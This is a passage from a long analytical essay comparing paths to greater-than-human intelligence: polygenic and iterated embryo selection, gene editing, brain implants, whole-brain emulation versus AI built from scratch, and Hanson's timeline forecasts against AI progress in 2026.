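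That 12% comes from comparing unrelated people, and some of it doesn't help a couple choose among their own embryos. Parents with high scores may also provide more books and money, for example, which benefit all their children whichever variants they inherit. Lin (2026), in *What do polygenic scores really predict?*, explains that researchers therefore have to compare people within the same family. *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs for intelligence* reports that predictions are weaker within families for cognitive and educational traits, but not for height. Emily Merchant, quoted by UC Davis, says the best score for educational attainment explains about 15% of the variation among unrelated white Americans, about 5% among siblings and almost none among people of colour.

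A geneticist's critique, *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, uses a large 2022 study of siblings to argue that no score built from common variants could capture more than 14% of the variation in IQ within families. The public score it considers captures 4.9%. At the 14% limit, the best of ten embryos would gain about 6 points. For comparison, when one person takes two tests a month apart, the results differ by an average of 8 points. *How to Make Superbabies*, an essay much more favorable to enhancement, also estimates a gain of about 6 points for ten embryos.

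The American company Nucleus Genomics reports a higher figure. According to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*, its model explains about 19% of the variation within families, and the company expects the best of ten embryos to score 7.2 points above the average one. The formula gives 7.1, so the estimated gain is consistent with the stated accuracy. The accuracy itself is harder to judge because it exceeds the supposed limit of 14%.

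Measurement error may explain part of the conflict. Nucleus evaluated its model with data from UK Biobank, a British health database whose intelligence test has 13 questions and takes a few minutes. People's scores on two occasions have a correlation of only about 0.6. If the 14% limit came from tests that noisy, it would correspond to about 23% of the variation in underlying ability, so 19% would be possible.

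The formula gives these expected gains in IQ points:

| Share of variation captured | Spread among siblings | Best of 5 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.5 | 8.7 | 11.5 | 18.8 |
| 19% | 4.6 | 5.4 | 7.1 | 11.6 |
| 14% | 4.0 | 4.6 | 6.1 | 10.0 |
| 4.9% | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

Real patients would gain less. A typical IVF cycle yields about five embryos, and the best one may not survive freezing or may fail to implant. Using the genetic predictors available in 2016, Branwen calculated that selecting the best of ten embryos would add about 3 IQ points, but only 0.4 to 0.7 points in a model based on two groups of IVF patients.

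Several companies sell polygenic embryo selection, including Genomic Prediction, Orchid, Herasight and Nucleus (Live Science, 2026). Nucleus says it can screen for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and offer predictions about traits that include intelligence (CBS News, *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*). In September 2026, an American advertising watchdog concluded that Nucleus had not shown it could accurately identify which embryo would have the highest IQ as an adult. Nucleus said it would appeal. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine had advised clinics in December 2025 that polygenic screening was not ready for use. *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (Porneso, 2026) describes scientists as divided.

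Nobody has measured the gain from embryo selection in actual children. The first baby selected as an embryo using scores for several traits was born in 2020, and the scores predict little in young children, so a proper test must wait until the 2040s.

### Repeated selection in the laboratory

Laboratories could get around the shortage of embryos and the length of a human generation if they could grow eggs and sperm from stem cells. Shulman and Bostrom call this iterated embryo selection. A laboratory reads the DNA of a batch of embryos and keeps the best. It extracts stem cells from those and turns them into eggs and sperm, which Shulman and Bostrom assume would take six months or less. It then combines the eggs and sperm to make new embryos and repeats the process. No child is born until the last round. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, whose abstract appears in *New article on in vitro iterated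 embryo selection*, calls a similar idea "in vitro eugenics".

Shulman and Bostrom estimate that selecting one embryo in ten would raise IQ by less than 65 points after five rounds and less than 130 after ten. They give these figures as upper limits because they expect returns to diminish. Adding 11.5 points for each round would give about 58 points after five rounds and 115 after ten. Ten rounds at six months each would take five years.

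These estimates assume that the predictor captures half the variation and that embryos in every round differ as much as ordinary siblings do. With a predictor that captures 19%, ten rounds would add at most about 71 points. The embryos would also become more alike as selection went on, leaving less variation to select from. With few original donors, inbreeding would bring together harmful recessive variants, which do damage only when a child inherits two copies. To prevent this, the laboratory would need many donors or would have to use some of its selection to remove those variants. Either way, the children would be less closely related to the parents who raised them.

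The polygenic predictor would probably become less accurate over successive generations. Many of the variants it uses have no effect of their own and are useful only because they sit near variants that do. Each new generation shuffles the DNA and separates some of these variants from the ones that matter. Animal breeders can measure every generation and correct the predictor, but the intermediate generations in a laboratory would never develop far enough to be tested, so an error in the first round could persist to the last.

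In 2016 Katsuhiko Hayashi and colleagues turned mouse skin cells into stem cells and then into eggs, which produced healthy and fertile pups. Doing the same with human cells has proved much harder. In *The first early human eggs from stem cells* (2026), the company Conception reports turning blood cells into stem cells and growing them into miniature ovaries that contain early eggs, but it has not yet brought those eggs to maturity. EARA's *Human and monkey stem cells develop into early sperm in mice* describes how researchers at the University of Pennsylvania got human stem cells to develop into early sperm-forming cells inside mice, but not into mature sperm. In *Male infertility and the premature commercialisation of in vitro spermatogenesis*, Delange (2026) considers claims of human sperm made entirely in the laboratory too uncertain to justify selling the technique.

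Another method has already produced human eggs that sperm can fertilize. Vazquez (2026), in *Creados óvulos humanos fecundables a partir de células de la piel*, describes preliminary work that made them by putting the nuclei of skin cells into donated eggs, using the technique that cloned Dolly the sheep. This could help infertile women, but it uses up one donated egg for every egg it makes, so it would not supply the large numbers that repeated selection needs.

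*Iterated embryo selection* reports that the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus is for the first birth from a stem-cell-derived egg or sperm by 2033. Repeated selection would be harder, because the cycle would have to work many times in a row without damage building up.

### Editing genes

Selection is limited to the variants that parents or donors carry. Editing changes the DNA directly, so in principle it could put every desired variant into a single embryo in one generation.

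Each edit would add very little. Lin and Plomin report that even the variants with the largest effects on cognitive ability account for less than 0.05% of the variation. If a variant makes up half of all copies of its gene in the population, changing one copy would add less than half an IQ point. Matching the 11.5 points from an ideal choice among ten embryos would therefore take at least two dozen successful edits, and probably many more, because most variants have smaller effects. Researchers would also have to know which variants cause the difference. A polygenic score can use a variant that is merely near the cause, but editing that variant would achieve nothing.

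Each edit also carries some risk of damaging DNA elsewhere in the genome, so current work on embryos concentrates on single genes that cause serious disease. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) reports on Origin Genomics, a New York company trying to show that the benefits of repairing such genes outweigh the risks. A more ambitious idea, which Bostrom calls "spell-checking", is to correct the many rare, mildly harmful mutations that everybody carries. Chemists might one day build a whole genome to order, but Branwen puts the cost at about $1 billion and thinks it probably won't be feasible for decades.

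### Connecting brains to computers

Brain-computer interfaces record or stimulate neurons, usually through implanted electrodes. They have relieved the symptoms of Parkinson's disease and helped paralysed people communicate and control robot arms. These uses all restore or replace a lost ability. An implant could be upgraded far more often than a genome, and an adult could benefit without waiting for a new generation.

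Bostrom nevertheless considers brain implants unlikely to produce superintelligence. Brain surgery is risky, and healthy people can already take in information quickly through their eyes and ears and get most of the benefit of a connected computer from a screen. Faster input would not help much if the brain could not understand the information any faster. Copying knowledge directly from one brain to another also looks infeasible, because each brain represents concepts in its own way. If the implant did most of the thinking, the result would be AI with a biological partner rather than cognitive enhancement.

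### Why enhancement is slow for humans

A child from an embryo chosen in late 2026 will turn 25 in about 2052. Repeated selection would take longer. If laboratories could start as soon as the forecast first birth in 2033, and all went well, the first children from five rounds of selection would be born around 2037. They would begin research careers in the early 2060s, later than Schons's optimistic date for a first human emulation. Faster selection in the laboratory would not shorten childhood, but species with shorter generations or larger broods might face much less delay.

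Human families are also small, and few people want to conceive through IVF when they don't need to. Branwen doubts that more than about 10% of Americans would ever use it for embryo selection. If 10% of children gained 7 IQ points each, the national average would rise by only 0.7. But the number of people with an IQ above 145, now about one in 740, would rise by about a third, because a 7-point gain makes such a score roughly four times as likely. That could noticeably speed up research, but it would hardly put enhanced people in charge of a civilization's future.

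Law and public opinion slow enhancement further. In surveys, between 13% and 28% of people approved of testing embryos for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom note that attitudes to IVF were similarly unfavorable before the first IVF birth in 1978 and improved greatly afterwards, so a successful demonstration might change minds. However, when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited twins in 2018, other scientists condemned the experiment, and a court later sent him to prison.

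### Whether selection can go beyond the existing range

All these gains are extrapolated from how genes affect people alive today. IQ tests compare people with one another, and nobody has had a meaningful score 100 points above the average. Variants that each add a fraction of a point in ordinary people may not keep adding up when thousands occur together. For example, a larger brain might not fit through the birth canal, or a faster one might be prone to seizures.

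Defenders of enhancement reply that breeders have pushed many traits far outside their original range. This is possible partly because chance produces only a small part of the range that existing genetic variants allow. Suppose 1,000 variants raise a trait equally and each is present half the time. Everyone then inherits the equivalent of 2,000 coin tosses, and nearly everyone gets close to 1,000 heads. A genome with 2,000 heads would be about 45 standard deviations above average on the genetic scale, so it never occurs by chance, but selection can move a population towards it without new mutations. Researchers in Illinois began selecting maize for oil in 1896, and over a century its oil content rose from about 5% to more than 20%. Chickens of a 2005 meat breed weighed more than four times as much at eight weeks as those of a 1957 line raised on the same feed.

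These results show that genetic effects can keep adding up over a huge range. But the modern chickens are prone to leg and heart problems, and oil content and body weight are easier to measure than mental ability. In the 1920s and 1930s the psychologist Robert Tryon bred "bright" and "dull" strains of rats based on their performance in a maze, and after seven generations the strains' scores barely overlapped. When L. V. Searle tested the rats on other tasks in 1949, the bright ones were not better learners in general. Selection for a polygenic score could similarly produce people who excel at IQ tests, or at staying in school, without a matching gain in scientific ability.

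Biological enhancement must also have a ceiling. Bostrom, writing in The Conversation in 2014, placed it far below the limits of machines, as Rees and Livio do. But enhancement could transform a civilization well before it reached that ceiling, and without exceeding abilities that some people already have. Branwen estimates that clones of the most able donors would be three or four standard deviations above average, even after allowing for the part of the donors' success that was not genetic. A generation with an average IQ of 145 would be at the lower end of that range. Repeated selection would need about four rounds to reach that average with Shulman and Bostrom's ideal predictor, or about seven with one that captures 19% of the variation, assuming the gains did not shrink from round to round.

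## Whether artificial intelligence is easier to build than a brain is to copy

Enhanced children take decades to grow up, so brain emulation was the only technology that ever looked likely to arrive on Earth before AI built from scratch. The economist Robin Hanson, a former AI researcher, has argued since the 1990s that emulation might well come first. His forecast now looks badly wrong, though parts of his argument still hold.

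### The case for emulation first

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) starts from the possibility that designing an intelligent system from scratch is one of the hardest tasks engineers will ever face. The brain is among the most complex systems known, and computers may match its raw power long before anyone understands it well enough to write an intelligent program.

Hanson compares copying a brain to porting software, which means moving a program to a new kind of machine. Programmers can port a program without understanding how it works, provided they understand the language it uses. In a brain, the equivalent of the language is the behaviour of small units such as synapses, cells or clusters of cells. Each unit has limited internal states and interacts with its neighbours in a limited number of ways, so Hanson argues that a good enough model of each must exist, though it may be hard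 to find. If engineers modelled every unit well enough and connected the models as in the original brain, the whole should behave like the original, even if nobody could explain why it was intelligent.

That proviso about the language has turned out to be demanding, because the language includes the update rules.

The argument also relies on steady improvement in scanning and computing. Computing has improved enormously, but estimates of what brain emulation requires have also risen. For illustration, Hanson assumed that running a brain at normal speed would take 10¹⁵ instructions per second and 10¹⁵ bits of fast memory. On the more recent figures given earlier, even a program that skipped idle synapses would need roughly 300 to 1,400 times as many operations per second and about 20 times as much memory.

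The last premise is that AI built from scratch would be slow to arrive. Hanson gives one reason in Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, which collects his 2008 exchange with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. He discusses Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart wanted to build tools that would help his team build better tools, and he understood what those tools would look like long before almost anyone else. Yet the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concludes that most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community as well as a few big ones. If intelligence is like that, AI developers would have to find all of those insights, while an emulation would copy a brain in which evolution had already combined them.

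Yudkowsky replied that what matters is how quickly a system's output feeds back into improving the system. He thought that human brains had this advantage over other animals and that Engelbart's team had too little of it.

### Where two to four centuries came from

In a talk, *The Age of Em*, Hanson describes gauging the slow pace of AI by asking researchers with at least 20 years' experience how far their own subfields had come in the past 20 years, as a share of the distance to human-level ability. They typically answered 5 to 10%, with no noticeable acceleration.

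If a field covers a fraction *f* of the distance in *T* years and continues at the same pace, the time remaining is

*T* / *f* − *T*.

If *T* is 20 years, an answer of 10% leaves 180 years to go and an answer of 5% leaves 380. Hanson rounds these figures to two to four centuries.

The research group AI Impacts lists the individual answers in *Hanson AI Expert Survey*. Melanie Mitchell put progress in analogical reasoning at 5%, Claire Cardie put natural language processing at 20%, and Aaron Dollar put robotic grasping at less than 1%. Boi Faltings said that constraint satisfaction, which includes problems such as timetabling, had passed human level 20 years earlier. Hanson collected these answers from about 15 people in various social settings, so they are more like informed conversations than a survey. Of the nine people who answered on acceleration, four said progress was speeding up, three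 said it was steady and two said it was slowing down.

A larger survey in 2016 asked machine learning researchers nearly the same question. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) applies the same arithmetic to both sets of answers, counting from 2020:

| Respondents | Number | Median years remaining | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's survey | about 15 | 372 | 2392 |
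| 2016 survey, at least 20 years in the field | 8 | 142 | 2162 |
| 2016 survey, at least 10 years | 38 | 86 | 2106 |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 36 | 2056 |
| 2016 survey, under 10 years | 69 | 24 | 2044 |

Hanson pointed out that the 2016 survey included many people with much less experience. Restricting it to veterans closes part of the gap, but leaves only eight people, and their median answer is still less than half the median in Hanson's survey. The two surveys also covered different subfields. Accelerating progress could explain why answers vary with experience, because a newcomer's answer reflects only the recent pace, while a veteran's averages it with slower decades. In the 2016 survey, 67% of respondents said that progress in their field was accelerating.

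Even an honest answer of 5% would be a poor basis for a straight-line forecast. If a field has covered 5% of the distance and its total progress doubles every ten years, it needs between four and five more doublings. Those take about 43 years, while a straight-line forecast gives 380. Such acceleration was plausible for AI because the computing power available to researchers grew roughly a thousandfold in the 20 years that Hanson's experts were looking back on. If that growth continued for 372 more years, computing power would increase by a factor of about 10⁵⁶. No physical computer could supply that, and evolution produced human brains with far less.

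In AI Impacts' 2019 interview *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson accepts that most researchers give much shorter timelines when asked directly, usually 40 or 50 years, but he doubts that anyone should believe them. Researchers gave dates about twice as far off when asked when most people would lose their jobs, although computers that can do everything more cheaply ought to take those jobs. Hanson attributes this to people's tendency to trust simple theories and neglect messy details when they think about something distant and abstract. This is a fair criticism of direct forecasts, but "what share of the distance to human level have you covered?" is also an abstract question, and there is no obvious reason to trust the answers to it more.

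In the interview, Hanson also argues against being impressed by the latest systems. Earlier booms had impressive demonstrations too, and AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, did not seem to him more unusual than past advances in computing. People with long experience could list the simplifying assumptions that made Go manageable, while newcomers saw a machine winning and thought general intelligence must be close. Hanson's position was reasonable in 2019, because similar reasoning had been right in every previous boom.

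### The case for AI first

Intelligence is often compared to flight because many designs can probably produce it. Engineers built aircraft without having to copy a bird, and more than a century after the first powered flight, nobody can build a working copy of a sparrow. AI developers can likewise use whichever design works. An emulation team has to copy one particular design, including every feature that matters and any that nobody has noticed yet.

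The analogy between aircraft and birds shows that a design for intelligence other than the brain may exist, but not that it will be easy to find. Aircraft carry far more and fly far faster than birds, but no aircraft finds its own food or repairs its own wings. AI could likewise surpass people at many tasks and remain poor at others for a long time.

Hanson contrasted copying a mind with programming one, and left out a third method, training, which produced modern AI. Developers start with a network containing a huge number of adjustable values and set it a task, such as predicting the next word in a text. An algorithm then repeatedly changes the values slightly to reduce the errors. Nobody writes down the steps for translating a sentence or proving a theorem, and researchers only partly understand how the finished network does these things. Like copying, training doesn't require a theory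 of intelligence, which was the main advantage Hanson saw in copying. Training also draws on human minds, but with much less effort than scanning requires, because people had already written down a great deal of what they know.

AI developers can also test ideas faster. They can change a program, train a small version and often have a result the same day. If each test took three hours, a team running them one after another could complete 720 in the three months it might take to grow one batch of neurons. Both kinds of team can run many tests at once, but another copy of a program needs only more computing time, whereas every tissue experiment uses up a sample. The advantage is smaller for the largest AI systems, which take months to train and don't always behave as the small versions did. It would also shrink if researchers ever collected enough data about brains, because the rest of the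 work on emulation is software too.

The difference in revenue may matter even more. Developers can sell AI before it is finished. A program that translates badly is still useful to a tourist, and the income from it can pay for a better one. Hanson's 1994 essay suggests that an unfinished emulation might be a "proto-upload" that got some important detail wrong, such as how hormones regulate emotion, and would probably go crazy or attempt suicide. Hanson expected large sums to flow only once emulations could do productive work. Until then, a project has little to sell except brain maps and microscopes, though other industries pay for the better chips it will need.

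### Where AI stands in late 2026

AI systems now do a substantial part of the work of programmers, mathematicians and AI researchers. According to the summary of a 2026 podcast episode, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, models complete software engineering tasks that would take a professional a full day. As an example of how quickly opinion changed, the summary quotes the programmer Andrej Karpathy, who called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and "alien tools" two months later.

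OpenAI measured how well its agents do its own research tasks in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026). Of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed an estimated 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March. This is the kind of feedback Yudkowsky had in mind in 2008, although people were still needed for the rest. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

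Mathematics has changed even faster. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a LessWrong analysis from December 2026, counted 32 resolutions in the previous six months among the 100 open problems that mathematicians discuss most, during a wave of AI results. That is more than from 1992 to 2025. The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quoted by Tabarrok (2026) in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, no longer expects anyone to need him to prove a theorem. He thinks the singularity, a runaway acceleration of technology, has already started but is "wildly unevenly distributed".

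These results are hard to reconcile with the answers Hanson collected. Cardie's 20%, given in 2013, implied that natural language processing would reach human level around 2093. Mitchell's 5% implied that analogical reasoning would take until about 2392. By 2026 AI systems were writing, translating and programming fluently, and finding proofs that mathematicians had failed to find for decades. Dollar's answer implied that robotic grasping would take nearly 2,000 more years. That is surely too long, but Aaronson's dishwasher suggests that Dollar was right to consider grasping one of the harder problems.

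AI does not yet outperform people at everything. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports forecasts of when AI will outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert answered 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record of prediction) answered 2047. The panel answered in April and May, before most of the year's results in mathematics.

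Those dates are close to the late 2040s, Schons's optimistic date for the first human emulation. If the panel were right about AI and Schons right about emulation, the two technologies would reach full human ability at about the same time. Even so, humanity is already AI-first, or very nearly, because AI can shape a civilization's future long before it beats the best professionals in every office job. AI already does a good deal of the research that determines what people build next, and nobody has emulated even a mouse.

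### What Hanson has said since

Hanson has shortened the forecast somewhat but kept its main features. The website for *The Age of Em* suggests that cheap emulations could arrive "within perhaps a century". Hanson's undated forecast in *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, one of a set by experts, gives a median date of about 2150 for human-level AI. It was written when the text generator GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E were in the news. Hanson was "pretty sure" that human-level AI would not come within thirty years, offered to bet on it, and still thought emulations "a bit more likely" than systems based on language models to get there first. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes another restatement, in which a great economic transition is likely "sometime in the next few centuries" if past trends continue.

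This caution comes partly from experience. Hanson left graduate school in physics after reading about impressive AI demonstrations in 1983, expecting machines to surpass people soon, and spent nine years in the field before deciding this had been a mistake. Since then Hanson has preferred to look at what the economy pays for. Far more is spent on human workers than on machines, more on machines than on computers, and more on computers than on AI. Hanson thought that people should start worrying about displacement once AI's share of this spending became high, and that the share had long been very low and was rising very slowly.

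This measure is less likely to mislead than a demonstration, but it responds slowly, since customers pay for a technology only after it works. AI's share of the economy is no longer rising very slowly. According to the podcast summary, Anthropic's revenue was growing at an annualised rate of 8,400%, an 85-fold increase in a year. That rate can't last, because the company's revenue would exceed the output of the world economy within a few years. Even so, Hanson's own measure now gives much less support to a date like 2150.

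### How much of the lead comes from money

The results since 2019 refute the forecast that human researchers, at the pace veterans reported, would need centuries to build AI from scratch. They don't show that Hanson was wrong about copying, since an emulation would still need no theory of intelligence. They also leave open whether emulation is possible within a century, because hardly anyone has tried to build one.

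Far more effort goes into AI than into brain emulation. The five biggest technology companies planned to spend more than $660 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. There is no comparable total for emulation, but fewer than 500 people work directly on it. Assuming each costs $400,000 a year, including equipment, the total would be under $200 million, and the companies would be spending more than 3,300 times as much. This comparison exaggerates the gap in research, because most of the companies' money buys data centres, many of which serve customers. Even if only 1% of it paid for research, that would be more than 33 times the assumed budget for emulation.

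AI companies spend roughly $100 billion every eight weeks, which is about what Schons estimates a human connectome would cost with today's equipment. Money is part of why AI came first, but AI got most of that money by producing things that people would buy. Investors favored it because a half-finished AI is useful, while a half-finished emulation mostly isn't. A government that cared about emulation for its own sake could have funded it anyway, but no government spent anything close to what AI companies spend now.

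Other advantages had less to do with AI itself. Graphics chips improved for years because people wanted better video games, and text accumulated on the internet because people wanted to write to one another. Both were available, and largely paid for, before AI developers learned how useful they were. The chips could also run emulations, but the text was no help in learning how a synapse changes over a few hours. That humans built AI first is therefore good evidence that AI was easier to build with the chips, data and money they happened to have, but weaker evidence that AI is easier in general.

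Whether AI is easier depends on whether "easier" means cheaper or sooner. It is not obvious which is cheaper. At ten times Schons's optimistic estimate, the first human emulation would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, which could be less than the companies planned to spend on AI infrastructure in 2026 alone. This comparison favors emulation, because Schons's estimate assumes further technical progress, while the spending on AI also pays for serving customers and for abilities beyond the human level. AI is clearly coming sooner. A larger budget for emulation would have narrowed the gap, but it would not have made neurons mature faster.

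AI is also easier to build in the sense that it is more forgiving of mistakes, and this advantage depends much less on human circumstances. An AI system that fails at half its tasks can still be worth using for the other half, and its developers can correct it later. A small error in an emulation can spoil the copy, and nobody can scan the original brain again.

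## Whether work on emulation produces artificial intelligence on the way

A civilization could put all its money into emulation and still get AI first, because the work emulation requires is also useful for building AI. Researchers must learn how neurons compute, trace them through microscope images, and build computers powerful enough to run the emulation. If these steps reliably produced AI before anyone had copied a brain, emulation-first civilizations would be rare whatever they preferred. But if the steps only made AI possible, a civilization wary of AI could still reach emulation first by choosing not to build AI.

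### Knowledge of how neurons compute

In a 2014 article in The Conversation, Bostrom expected emulation research to "spill over into neuromorphic AI" before it produced even a "distorted human-ish mind". A faithful copy, with the original's beliefs, desires and personality, would come later still. Neuromorphic AI has the advantage because programmers can use a principle of the brain as soon as someone discovers it, whereas an emulation needs every important detail. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of a chapter of Bostrom's book, gives this spillover as a reason to doubt that people should promote emulation.

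Eth accepts that the link exists but argues that nanoscale neural probes would favour emulation. These devices, which nobody has built yet, would be small enough to study what happens inside a synapse and would work in large numbers across the brain. In Eth's view, emulation mainly requires details, many of them smaller than a cell, while neuromorphic AI mainly requires concepts. Neurons compute in their branches as well as their cell bodies, and about 200 less common signalling chemicals act alongside the ten or so common ones. Cells can also behave differently in a dish, so researchers would have to observe all this in a living brain, which Eth thinks they could do only with the probes. Engineers could probably build neuromorphic AI without them, because they can fill gaps in their understanding with their own algorithms.

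Eth concedes that probes would also speed up neuromorphic AI relative to de novo AI, but replies that neuromorphic AI and emulation depend on similar science and would probably arrive close together, so a small push could reverse their order. De novo AI is more likely to arrive at a quite different time. Suppose, with invented dates, that a civilization would reach neuromorphic AI in year 100 and emulation in year 105 without probes, but in years 90 and 85 with them. If de novo AI would otherwise arrive in year 140, the probes make the civilization emulation-first. If de novo AI arrives in year 60, the civilization is AI-first with or without probes. Humanity's situation looks much more like this second case.

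Emulation might not need probes. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap proposed combining scans of dead tissue with experiments on neurons in dishes, though Eth doubts that this would yield enough detail. Zanichelli and colleagues also expect researchers to manage without probes, by inferring how neurons behave from structure, and they consider neural dust, a kind of tiny implant, speculative. Eth's doubts seem most justified for the update rules, which nobody has observed across a whole living brain. But probes that revealed those rules would also show AI developers how brains learn, which is probably what they most want to know. Probes might therefore give emulation less of an advantage than Eth hopes.

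### How much AI owes to neuroscience

The history of AI gives some idea of how easily knowledge about brains turns into AI. *The brain as a blueprint* (2025), a survey of brain-inspired methods, credits neuroscience with enabling the advances in deep learning "in large part". Gershman (2024), in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, agrees that the brain loosely inspired neural networks, but finds that ideas since then have mostly flowed from AI to neuroscience.

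One of Gershman's examples is the convolutional network, which long dominated computer vision. In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described cells in the visual cortex that respond to light in one part of the visual field, and in 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima designed a network based on their work. Such networks apply identical filters at every position in an image, but the cells Hubel and Wiesel described varied in shape, and the areas they responded to ranged from 4 to 10 degrees across. Using identical filters was unrealistic but proved very useful, because a network that reuses its filters has far fewer values to learn.

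Gershman's other example is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto published a model of animal learning in 1981 and a better one in 1990, based on largely the same experiments. In between, Sutton had worked out temporal difference learning, a method that corrects each prediction using the one that follows it. Gershman argues that if the animal data had been enough to inspire the method, the two would probably have found it by 1981. The evidence that dopamine neurons do something similar came later.

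The transformer, the design behind today's language models, owes even less to biology. *Counterfactual Reasoning as the Missing Link Between Statistical AI and Human Cognition* notes that attention, the transformer's central mechanism, did not come from studies of brain circuits. An article in The Transmitter calls transformers "un-brain-like" because they have no internal dynamics and cannot tell time.

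The MICrONS project, short for Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks, is a more direct test, because improving AI was one of its aims. It mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex and recorded the activity of many of its neurons. Patel, who worked on the project, asks in *Neuroscience → AI* (2023) why it did not have a bigger impact on AI, and answers that engineering intelligence "mostly just needs more Data and more Compute". Programmers can test an idea about the brain cheaply, but emulation research consists largely of expensive experiments, and Patel sees little sign that such experiments have helped large AI systems.

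A rough calculation from 2026 puts neuroscience's contribution to future AI progress at 3% on average, with zero the most likely figure. On that basis, an extra $100 million for emulation would bring AI forward by about a day. The estimate may not apply to a civilization that spent a thousand times as much. Human developers also had a method that was already working, so they had little reason to look for another in brain data. If their progress had stalled, they might have looked harder. *The brain as a blueprint* recommends that AI researchers test several discoveries, including the small circuits of inhibitory neurons and the brain's use of rhythmic activity.

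The likely order of steps in emulation research is a stronger reason to expect spillover. If the first emulations are generic, as Schons expects, they will count as neuromorphic AI, so an emulation programme would produce AI before it could copy a particular person. The first emulations would be too expensive to spread far, but anyone who knew the update rules that made them work could try those rules in smaller, cheaper networks.

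### Tracing neurons without general AI

Mapping the wiring of the worm's 300 neurons by hand took 16 years. Zanichelli and colleagues report that manual tracing in early dense maps averaged 11.2 hours per neuron. At that rate, tracing a human brain would take about 480 million person-years. Software now does the first pass, but correcting just the nearby branches of one mouse pyramidal neuron's output fibre still takes about 40 hours. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) cites an estimate of 300,000 to a million person-years for proofreading a whole mouse brain, which would take up over 97% of the project's budget.

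Google's PATHFINDER, the tool behind the eightyfold saving mentioned earlier, proposes many ways of joining fragments into neurons. A separate network then examines a larger region of the image and scores the plausibility of each resulting shape. On high-quality images of mouse cortex, this let proofreaders complete up to 84 times as much per hour. Januszewski and Rieger (2026), in *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping*, report that training PATHFINDER partly on artificial neuron shapes reduced its errors by a further 4.4%, which would save 157 person-years on a mouse brain. If proofreading time is proportional to the number of errors, the whole brain would have needed about 3,600 person-years before that reduction, which is consistent with an 84-fold saving on the original 300,000.

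PATHFINDER is far from general intelligence, and simpler software can help too. In *Autoproof*, Huang, Katz and colleagues (2025) trained a model on corrections people had already made to a fly's wiring map. The model could deliver 90% of the value of one proofreading procedure for a fifth of the cost. It also automatically attached 200,000 stray fragments, which would have taken a proofreader four years.

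A civilization could trace its neurons with narrow software, but the same methods can also lead to much more capable AI. Convolutional networks, which trace neurons well, were in practical use by 1989, and fluent language models followed about three decades later. Human engineers spent much of that time waiting for faster chips. A civilization with similar technology might have a few decades in which it could map brains but not yet build general AI. It would reach emulation first only if everything else emulation requires was ready within that period.

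A vast workforce could replace the best software, but it would be expensive. Proofreading a whole brain would cost about $3 trillion if each neuron took 3.5 hours, as it did for experts in the human sample, and workers cost $10 an hour, as outsourced proofreaders do. Ten million people could finish it in 15 years for $200 billion a year, less than a third of what the five biggest technology companies planned to spend on AI infrastructure in 2026. *Focused Proofreading* (2014) warns that tracing by traditional methods takes weeks of training or more, which rules out most casual volunteers, but this matters much less for people who do the job for 15 years. The civilization would have to pay again for every new brain, but it could run as many copies of the first emulation as its computers allowed.

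Molecular barcoding may offer another way to avoid tracing. Researchers give each neuron a distinctive combination of molecules, so that they can match distant pieces of the same cell without following every branch between them. Twenty-five markers, each either present or absent, give about 34 million combinations. A human brain has far more neurons than that, but few neurons that share a barcode would also be connected, and their positions would help to tell them apart. Zanichelli and colleagues report that a leading method of delivering barcodes through the bloodstream reaches only 5 to 20% of brain cells, so barcoding a whole brain is not yet possible.

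An emulation needs the electrical properties of 86 billion neurons, which neither barcodes nor ten million proofreaders could set. Researchers increasingly fit their brain models using automatic differentiation, which calculates how each setting affects the error. AI developers use the same technique to train networks. No method yet exists for predicting a neuron's behaviour from its structure, and it will probably be a trained network when it does. Emulation therefore seems to require some machine learning, though not an AI that can do research or run a company.

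### Computers large enough for a brain

Hardware is the only major technology that Eth considers directly necessary for all three routes to machine intelligence. Emulation needs the most hardware because it has to reproduce so much detail. The 20,000 or so high-end chips needed for one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model at once, if each copy used 8 to 16 chips.

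Today's chips also suit AI much better than brain emulation. An H100 can perform about 1,000 trillion operations a second on the large matrix multiplications that dominate AI, but only 67 to 130 trillion on the irregular arithmetic of a brain simulation. This gap is partly an accident of human history, since engineers designed these chips with AI in mind.

In any civilization, emulating a brain would probably take more computing power than running an equally capable AI, because an emulation also reproduces the biology that carries out the thinking. The researcher Joe Carlsmith's central estimate in 2020 was that 10¹⁵ operations a second could match the brain's cognitive work. An efficient emulation would need 300 to 1,000 times as many. If the computing power available for a given price doubled every two years, there would be enough to run the AI 16 to 20 years before there was enough to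 run the emulation. The estimate covers only running the AI. Training one takes far more computation, though developers can spread it over months, and they also have to find a method that works.

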